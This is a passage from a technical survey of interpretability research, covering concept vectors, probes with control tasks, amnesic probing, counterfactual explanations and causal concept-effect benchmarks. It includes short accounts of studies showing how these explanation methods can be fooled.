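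In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published automatic concept-based explanation (ACE), which was meant to remove that dependence on the user's guesses. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), ACE cuts images into segments at several scales, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. Each group, perhaps car tyres or windows, becomes a candidate concept. Later methods replaced the grouping step with matrix factorisation, and Kumar and Ahuja place sparse autoencoders in the same family.

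Researchers have had trouble evaluating these methods. ACE's evaluation painted over a concept's segments in grey and measured the loss of accuracy. Like deleting pixels, this tests the network on kinds of images it was not trained on. Kumar and Ahuja found that each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures. They proposed that, at a minimum, replacing the discovered concepts with random ones should lower the faithfulness score, and found that earlier measures failed this check.

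### Depending on the examples

The same concept can yield quite different vectors, depending on the photographs that define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well within each collection. Those for rocks scored 92.6 and 82.8, where guessing gives 50 and a perfect score is 100. But the two rock vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.024, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The average similarity across all 32 concepts was about 0.08.

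The toy network that rates film reviews shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for exclamation marks and uses only reviews with five words of praise. Those with four exclamation marks have the activations (9, 1), and those with none have (5, 5). The vector between them points along (1, −1). The score is the sum of the two activations, so moving in this direction doesn't change it. The sensitivity is therefore 0, which is correct for these reviews.

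A second researcher uses reviews with no praise. A review with four exclamation marks gives (4, 0) and one with none gives (0, 0), so the vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1. That is also correct for these reviews, but the researcher would get a sensitivity of 1 for every other review too, including those where exclamation marks don't affect the score. Each vector separates its own examples perfectly, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the error.

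Entanglement can also produce a misleading vector. Suppose the reviews with four exclamation marks also have five words of praise, while the comparison reviews have one word of praise and no exclamation marks. The activations are then (9, 1) and (1, 1), and the vector is again (1, 0). The sensitivity of 1 comes entirely from the praise, although the vector is labeled "exclamation marks".

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed that real CAVs can be entangled in this way. A vector for "striped" may also encode "red", or even a location if the examples had stripes on the right-hand side of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues re-examined an application of CAVs to skin cancer, entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable, and changing the negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. Kim and colleagues had expected related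 concepts to overlap and had proposed training a classifier on one concept against another, such as stripes against dots, but this helps only if the user knows which concepts might be confused. Nicolson and colleagues still considered CAVs usable, and recommended computing them at several layers and checking the overlap between related concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined an explanation that accounted for the class "bathroom" with toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All five were harder to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom" itself. If a network can barely detect bathtubs, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. But a concept could also be hard to learn because the object is small or has few labelled examples, so this result casts doubt on the explanation without disproving it.

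Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that altering only the concept examples can change which concepts appear important. They left the network and the photographs of the class alone, and changed each pixel of the concept examples by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. For each example, they searched for a change that moved its activations towards the average for another set of images. When that set was unrelated photographs, stripes could stop appearing important for zebras. When it was images of a honeycomb texture, the altered photographs of corgis made "corgi" appear important for honeycombs.

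Retraining TCAV's classifier against new random images did not prevent the false result, even when Brown and Kvinge averaged over 70 random sets. Stripe images they had altered using one network also removed the measured importance of stripes in two networks with different designs. The attack also worked on faceted feature visualisation, a 2021 technique for picturing what a single neuron responds to, because that technique also relies on a linear classifier trained on examples.

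An attacker would need access to the concept images, so the attack poses little threat to researchers who collect their own. The risk is greater for auditors who accept a concept set from the company they are auditing. For everyone else, the experiment mainly shows how much a TCAV result depends on a few dozen photographs.

### A probe with a test of use

The first half of TCAV is a linear probe. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), three groups independently introduced linear probes for the internal layers of deep networks in 2016, two in NLP and one in computer vision. Kim and colleagues cited the computer vision paper, by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. They also thanked Chris Olah for the use of image-generation code. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" a few years later, so at least some people on the two sides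 knew each other's work.

The classifier may not be necessary. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, computed the CAV by subtracting the average activation over all the images from the average over the concept images. They showed that this gives the same direction as the usual classifier under strong assumptions, including that both sets of activations spread out equally in every direction. In practice, the results were similar and took on average 46 times less computation. Other researchers were already using differences between averages to make steering vectors, which they add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour.

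The second half of TCAV, the directional derivative, measures whether the output changes as the activations move in the direction that the probe found. Most NLP probing studies had no such step. A researcher would train a probe to predict, say, the tense of a sentence from a model's activations, and take high accuracy as evidence that the model represented tense. Researchers often also suggested that the model used tense to perform its task. NLP researchers soon found problems with both conclusions.

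### When the probe does the learning

Part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, was a standard test. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported in 2018 that probes did almost as well on an untrained recurrent network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found the same with ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on a network that combined ELMo's vectors for single words using random weights.

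The untrained network had learned nothing from context, but its activations still carried the identity of each word. Most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure this memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a conjunction. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

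The fixed labels matter because if every occurrence of "cat" received a new random label, no probe could do better than chance on new text, and selectivity would add no information beyond the accuracy.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The same kind of probe, when trained to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, did slightly better on the random control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, mostly didn't improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

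Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. These are the results for linear probes on parts of speech:

| Source of the activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does well there probably relies less on memorised words and more on information the model computed from context.

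Hewitt and Liang cited neither the TCAV paper nor Adebayo and colleagues, who had trained networks on shuffled labels a year earlier. Besides Zhang and Bowman, they discussed a 2017 study by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that image networks could memorise random labels. Moritz Hardt co-wrote that study and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The two fields may therefore have taken their random controls from a shared source rather than from each other.

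Other NLP researchers accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, and the task is nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test had found the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the probe solves the control task by itself, because the activations may already contain what is needed.

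*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to the two accuracies, measuring how many bits are needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so memorisation raises the total.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers nevertheless adopted control tasks and credited the earlier work. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probes and cite Hewitt and Liang. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could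 score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results, which cover Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat this control.

### Encoded but not used

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this distinction by training models on a task where one kind of information could not help.

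The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues selected about 70,000 past-tense sentence pairs from a standard dataset. Because tense never varied, keeping track of it did not help a model trained on these pairs. They trained a comparison model of the same kind on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both models for tense, using sentences in both tenses, and made sure the probe could not rely on verbs from its training data.

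In one model design, the probe reached 82.93% accuracy on the ordinary model and 82.79% on the model that did not need tense for its task, against 50% for guessing. Anyone who took probe accuracy as a sign of use would have wrongly concluded that the second model used tense too. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of the information came from word vectors already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letter of a string. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant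 information. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, because a model can't use information it doesn't contain.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) went further and removed the information. Two of its authors, Jacovi and Goldberg, also wrote the standard definition of faithfulness. To remove tense, for example, the researcher trains a linear probe for it, deletes from the activations every direction the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. This is repeated until no linear probe can do better than always guessing the most common answer. The researcher then runs the altered activations through the rest of the model and measures how much worse it performs.

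In the toy network, a review with three words of praise and one exclamation mark has the activations (4, 2) and a score of 6. Deleting the exclamation-mark direction, (1, −1), changes the activations to (3, 3). The number of exclamation marks can no longer be recovered, but the score is still 6. Deleting the praise direction, (1, 1), instead gives (1, −1) and a score of 0, so the network uses only the praise count to compute the score, even though the original activations encode both counts.

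Any deletion might damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the removal of the same number of random directions. They tested the final layer of BERT, which without any removal predicted about 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in its input:

| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
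| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. In a related experiment, where BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing part-of-speech information changed its predictions from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, although six data points would be very unlikely to reveal one.

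Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations were important, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, its accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same information from middle layers, BERT became somewhat worse at filling in hidden words, so it may use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it also removes anything correlated with the property. Later layers sometimes recovered the removed information. Elazar and colleagues therefore advised caution in drawing causal conclusions, even from an experiment designed to support them.

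TCAV and amnesic probing both test whether a model uses a concept. TCAV calculates how an infinitely small step along the concept's direction affects the output, and this effect can be zero if the output has levelled off. Amnesic probing makes a large change to the activations, which can leave the model with activations that no sentence would produce. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the same debate in later mechanistic work, where researchers have called for causal tests of sparse autoencoders, much as Elazar and colleagues did for probes.

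### A neuron with three meanings

Probes and CAVs start from a concept and look for a direction that represents it. Researchers can also start from a direction, such as a single neuron, and infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it most. Kim and colleagues used a version of this method to check their CAVs. For example, they sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to the CAV for "CEO" and found that the most similar ones showed pinstripes.

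Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), including Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who had also worked on TCAV, found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that interpreting a neuron from the inputs that activate it most can be seriously misleading. They looked at neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out or handing over objects. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

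To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Annotators noted any pattern they saw in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the random sets. The similar rate for random directions weakens the evidence that neurons have meanings. Each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

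Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed most of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include some that are related. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one collection to another. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since they differed considerably in how readily they saw one.

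The study covered the final layer of one model, with only an informal look at two others. It didn't show that directions in BERT are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily for between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions keep their meaning across different kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on more than one dataset to identify them.

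## Counterfactual explanations and the effect of a single concept, 2017–2022

Amnesic probing deletes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it. Anyone who can run the model can do a simpler test by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, 2017) wanted to turn this into advice for people affected by automated decisions. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that their £30,000 income was too low but £45,000 would have been enough.

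In "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as giving people no binding right to an explanation. They thought people should get one anyway, so that they could understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one next time. A lender can serve those purposes by telling a rejected applicant what income would have led to approval, without revealing how the model works.

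### The nearest input that changes the decision

To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model $f$ fixed and search for a new input $x'$ that is close to the applicant's data $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises inputs that miss the desired output, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. In practice, they raise $\lambda$ in steps until the output is close enough. For $d$, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically differs between people, and then adding up the results.

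Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £2,500 scores 35. Raising income to £45,000 or savings to £10,000 would be enough. Each change's distance is its size divided by the feature's typical deviation, and the explanation presents the change with the smaller distance. If the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for savings, the distances are 15/10 = 1.5 for income and 7.5/2.5 = 3 for savings, so the explanation presents the change in income. If savings typically deviate by £10,000 instead, their distance falls to 0.75 and the explanation presents the change in savings, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

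Adding up absolute changes also keeps the advice short, because it favours a large change to one variable over small changes to several. Plain squared distances would give the same applicant two targets, an income of £33,000 and savings of £8,500.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. With plain squared distances, the search produced race values of 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it produced a grade average of −1.6. The weighted absolute distance gave readable results, such as that the network would have predicted an average grade for one Black student with an exam score of 28 if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

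A counterfactual that changes a student's race shows that the network used race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignored it. None of the final counterfactuals for white students changed their race, even though they came from the same network.

### Several answers to choose from

Most decisions have many counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues ran their search from several random starting points, which often led to different solutions, and suggested giving people a varied selection. This helps an applicant who wants options, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation of why the model rejected the application, because someone, usually the lender, has to choose which of the true counterfactuals to report.

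The search also treats the variables as independent. A person whose income rises by £15,000 will probably save more, so a smaller rise might have been enough. Wachter and colleagues accepted this limitation, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner could exploit the search. Many methods start from the applicant's own data and adjust it step by step to lower the objective, so they stop at the first local minimum they reach. Slack and colleagues trained models in which men and women had to make equally large changes on average, but a tiny alteration to the men's data led the search to a much smaller change. In one loan model, the alteration was adding half a year to their age. An auditor comparing the two groups would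 see equal treatment, but the owner could secretly add the half year and give men an easier route to approval.

On data about loans and violent crime, this made the favoured group's changes 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy. It worked against four search methods, including the original one. Adding noise to the starting point, allowing fewer variables to change and using a simpler model all made the explanations more robust. Wachter and colleagues' procedure already used random starting points, so some of the weakness comes from implementations that start only at the applicant's data.

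### Borrowing part of another photograph

Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images, because searching for a small change in the pixels that alters the network's output tends to find an adversarial example, where a change too small to see makes the network give a wrong label. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual has to be an input that could really occur, as well as one close to the original, and that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images.

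*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) took the changes to an image from a second photograph instead of generating new pixels. Suppose a network labels a bird as a crested auklet and the user wants to know why the label was not red-faced cormorant. The method needs a second photograph that the network labels as a cormorant. The network's convolutional layers turn each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, with 512 activations in each cell. The method tries copying each of the 49 cormorant cells into each of the 49 auklet positions, 2,401 swaps in all, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of "cormorant". It repeats this until the label changes, then shows the user the matching regions of the two photographs, such as the beaks.

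These swaps fit the definition of activation patching, although Goyal and colleagues used them to find regions of a picture rather than parts of a network. On average, the predicted label changed after 5.3 swaps between pictures of similar species and 7.4 swaps between pictures of randomly chosen species.

The selected regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, but on the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues called their explanations "faithful by design" because they come directly from the network being explained. But perhaps no photograph could produce a grid with legs where the head should be. The cut-and-paste picture shown to the user is only an illustration, and the search never runs it through the network. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) addresses the mismatched body parts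 by requiring the swapped regions to be semantically consistent, and draws on several photographs instead of one.

Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach 26 graduate students to tell pairs of species apart. Students who saw counterfactuals after a mistake later got 78.77% of test questions right, compared with 74.29% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.09% for those who learned only that they were wrong. The study was too small to show that counterfactuals teach better than Grad-CAM maps, since the difference was significant only at the 51% confidence level.

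### Rewriting the sentence

For text, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained the language model T5 to edit examples. They hid the words with the largest gradients in the model to be explained, then trained T5 to restore them given the example's label. To explain a prediction, they hid important words again but gave T5 the opposite label. T5 proposed 15 ways to fill the gaps, and a search adjusted how much text to hide, looking for a small edit that changed the prediction.

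The edits changed every film-review prediction in the test and altered 17.3% of the words on average. For multiple-choice reading questions, they succeeded 91.5% of the time but altered 33.1% of the words. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly hidden words instead of words chosen by the gradient, the film-review edits altered 25.7% of the words and the success rate on reading questions fell to 79.9%. In this comparison, the plain gradient was therefore better than random selection at finding words worth editing.

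Changing "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of an enthusiastic review was enough to make the review classifier's prediction negative, which exposed a flaw in the classifier. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits and found that the editor inserted or removed numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. Unlike a TCAV user, they did not have to think of ratings as a concept beforehand.

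Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had rewritten the same reviews to reverse their meaning. On 76 reviews, the two kinds of edit were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is to be expected, since people were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE was designed to change only the classifier's prediction. They took the difference as a sign that one input can have several informative edits. They could not guarantee that an edit was minimal, because part of it might have been enough to change the prediction. They also measured fluency with T5, the same model that generated the edits, so the scores are weak evidence that the edits resemble real reviews.

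*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits independently of the model being explained. It uses GPT-2, trained on 186,451 pairs of related sentences, each labelled with a type of change, such as negation, insertion or a swapped word. A user can pick the type of change and mark where it should happen. The program discards outputs to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowdworkers judged between 76% and 86% of a sample to be fluent.

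Wu and colleagues argued for also looking at edits that leave the prediction unchanged. A sentiment classifier that rates "It is great for kids" as positive should change its prediction when "kids" becomes "no one", but theirs did not. A search for only those edits that flip the prediction would have missed this error. But Polyjuice generates its edits without using the classifier, so *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how far they explain the classifier's behavior. Polyjuice also needs example pairs to learn from, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that these do not exist for every task.

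### Changing a concept and observing it

All these edits show that some change alters a prediction, but they don't measure how much a concept such as colour or food quality matters, because an edit may change several things at once. In causal inference, "counterfactual" usually refers to what would have happened if one thing had been different. Slack and colleagues noted that this literature uses the word differently.

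Yash Goyal also led a paper that used the causal meaning, with a different group that included Been Kim. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $I$ is an image and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The symbol $do$ means that somebody sets the concept while leaving everything else alone. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and those may differ in other ways.

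A dataset could contain 100 horizontal bars, 90 red and 10 green, and 100 vertical bars, 10 red and 90 green. A network that classified every bar correctly and ignored colour would label 90 of the 100 red bars "horizontal" and 10 of the 100 green ones, so the observed difference between colours would be 0.8. But repainting a bar would never change its label, so the causal effect of colour would be 0. When Goyal and colleagues trained a network on such data, it learned to ignore colour, but TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0.

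They then varied the proportions and repainted the bars to find the true effect of colour on each network:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
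| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so a score of 1.00 doesn't contradict an effect of 0.58. TCAV does fail in the 60/40 case, because a user would take 0.76 as evidence that colour matters.

Hair color is harder to change in a real photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers together with labels for the class and the concept. They generated pairs of images by keeping the numbers and the class fixed and switching the concept label, then averaged the difference in the classifier's output over many pairs to get the estimate in the table.

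The generator can be confounded too. If most bicycles in its training photographs stand near cars, it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues proposed two checks. A meaningless label, attached at random to half the images, should have almost no effect, and in a test on coloured digits its effect was 0.003. The class label should have a large effect, and its effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Failing either check suggests a problem, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong. To explain a single prediction, a user would need a version of the method that starts from a particular image. That version was accurate on the digits but found only about half the true effect in photographs of bathrooms and showers with objects pasted into them.

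### Making a model forget

Text generators in 2020 were not good enough to change one concept and nothing else. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a politician. A classifier might label it negative because of the politician or because of the adjectives, and the choice of politician affects the adjectives. Deleting the name isn't enough, because the rest of the article may still identify the politician.

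They changed the model's representation of the text instead. Starting with a copy of BERT, they continued its training with an added penalty whenever a small classifier could recover the concept from its activations. To stop BERT from forgetting related concepts as well, they trained it to keep those predictable. They then trained a sentiment classifier on the new representation $\phi^{CF}$ and averaged the difference from the original:

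$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[\mathcal{N}'(\phi^{CF}(x)) - \mathcal{N}(\phi(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ and $\mathcal{N}'$ are the old and new classifiers and $n$ is the number of texts.

Like amnesic probing, this method removes a concept and measures the effect, but it also controls for correlated concepts that the researcher has thought of. It can only remove a concept, so it can estimate the effect of not mentioning the food in a review but not of changing the food from good to bad. It also compares two separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. The same objection applies to retraining a network after deleting pixels.

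### A test with human-written pairs

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to write the missing counterfactuals. The workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each for all four aspects and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. Amir Feder, who had worked on both CaCE and CausaLM, and Atticus Geiger were among the co-authors.

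With a pair of texts, the true effect on a model is just the difference between its two outputs. An explanation method has to predict that difference from the original review. Its error is the average distance between prediction and truth:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{N}(x') - \mathcal{N}(x),\; \mathcal{E}(x, c')\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $\mathcal{E}$ is the explanation method and $c'$ is the new value of the concept. Abraham and colleagues measured distance in three ways, for the direction of the effect, its size, and both together. They trained the models on only one text from each group of related reviews, so that the models couldn't learn the effects from the pairs themselves.

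The methods included TCAV, CausaLM, a version of Shapley values for concepts, and INLP, the repeated deletion of directions used in amnesic probing. There were also some very simple ones. One found another real review with the desired combination of aspects, ran the model on it, and reported the difference from the original. Another, the S-Learner, fitted a logistic regression to the model's outputs using only the four aspect labels. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

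| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matched real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Observed difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

The matched review gave the best estimates of size and nearly the best of direction. The regression had the lowest combined error. INLP's good result on direction did not carry over to GPT-2, where it scored 1.00, no better than a random answer.

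The comparison was not entirely fair. The matched review and the regression both used the direction of the change and a classifier's guesses about the other aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither. Without information about whether the food is getting better or worse, a method will often predict an effect in the wrong direction, so TCAV's score of 1.00 may partly reflect missing information. But TCAV and ConceptSHAP had access to the model's internals, and one might have hoped that this would help them more. The success of the matched review supports Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query the model directly where possible.

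*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) responds to the benchmark by training a second model to imitate the original on both the real reviews and approximate counterfactual texts, so that it can predict what the original would output if a review were changed.

### What else the edit changed

Even careful human edits can change more than the intended concept. In one CEBaB pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The edit nominally changed the ambiance from negative to unmentioned, but it reversed the whole review, so the rating rose from one star to five. In another pair, a writer who wanted to mention noise changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel.

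Such cases seem to be a minority. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value, and a pair counted only if the labels for the other three aspects stayed the same. But the labellers could check only the aspects on their list. In 176 cases, two people made the same requested edit to the same review, and the results usually differed by at most one star. According to *AutoCAD* (2022), people who rewrite text also tend to make the same few kinds of edit, which can strengthen misleading patterns in a dataset or introduce new ones.

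To measure the effect of one property, an experimenter needs minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in that property and little else. Both inputs should be plausible, and someone has to check that the intended property changed and the others didn't. Keeping a pair minimal can conflict with keeping it plausible. If only one number in a student's file changes, the new file may describe a student who couldn't exist, while rewriting a review until it reads naturally may also change its tone.

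*LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark for language models, specifies the causal process behind each text before generating it. Changing one concept also changes any concepts that depend on it, and the benchmark generates a second text from the updated list. This makes clear what should change and what should stay the same, but only under the causal process the benchmark's designers chose.

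## Causal mediation analysis inside language models, 2020–2022

A minimal pair shows that changing one property of a text changes a model's output, but not which parts of the model carry the change. Statisticians and epidemiologists had developed causal mediation analysis for a similar problem, separating the several routes by which a medical treatment can affect a patient. In 2020, NLP researchers began using it on the neurons and attention heads of language models.

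### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl imagined a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is a mediator because the drug influences how much aspirin patients take, which in turn influences their recovery.

The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it, with patients free to use aspirin as they like. To get the natural direct effect, one gives the drug but keeps each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it. To get the natural indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. In symbols,

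$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

where $x$ means taking the drug, $x^*$ means not taking it, $Y$ is recovery, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient would take under $x$.

James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the same direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure". Pearl cited them and, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), adopted their definition and changed the name to "natural".

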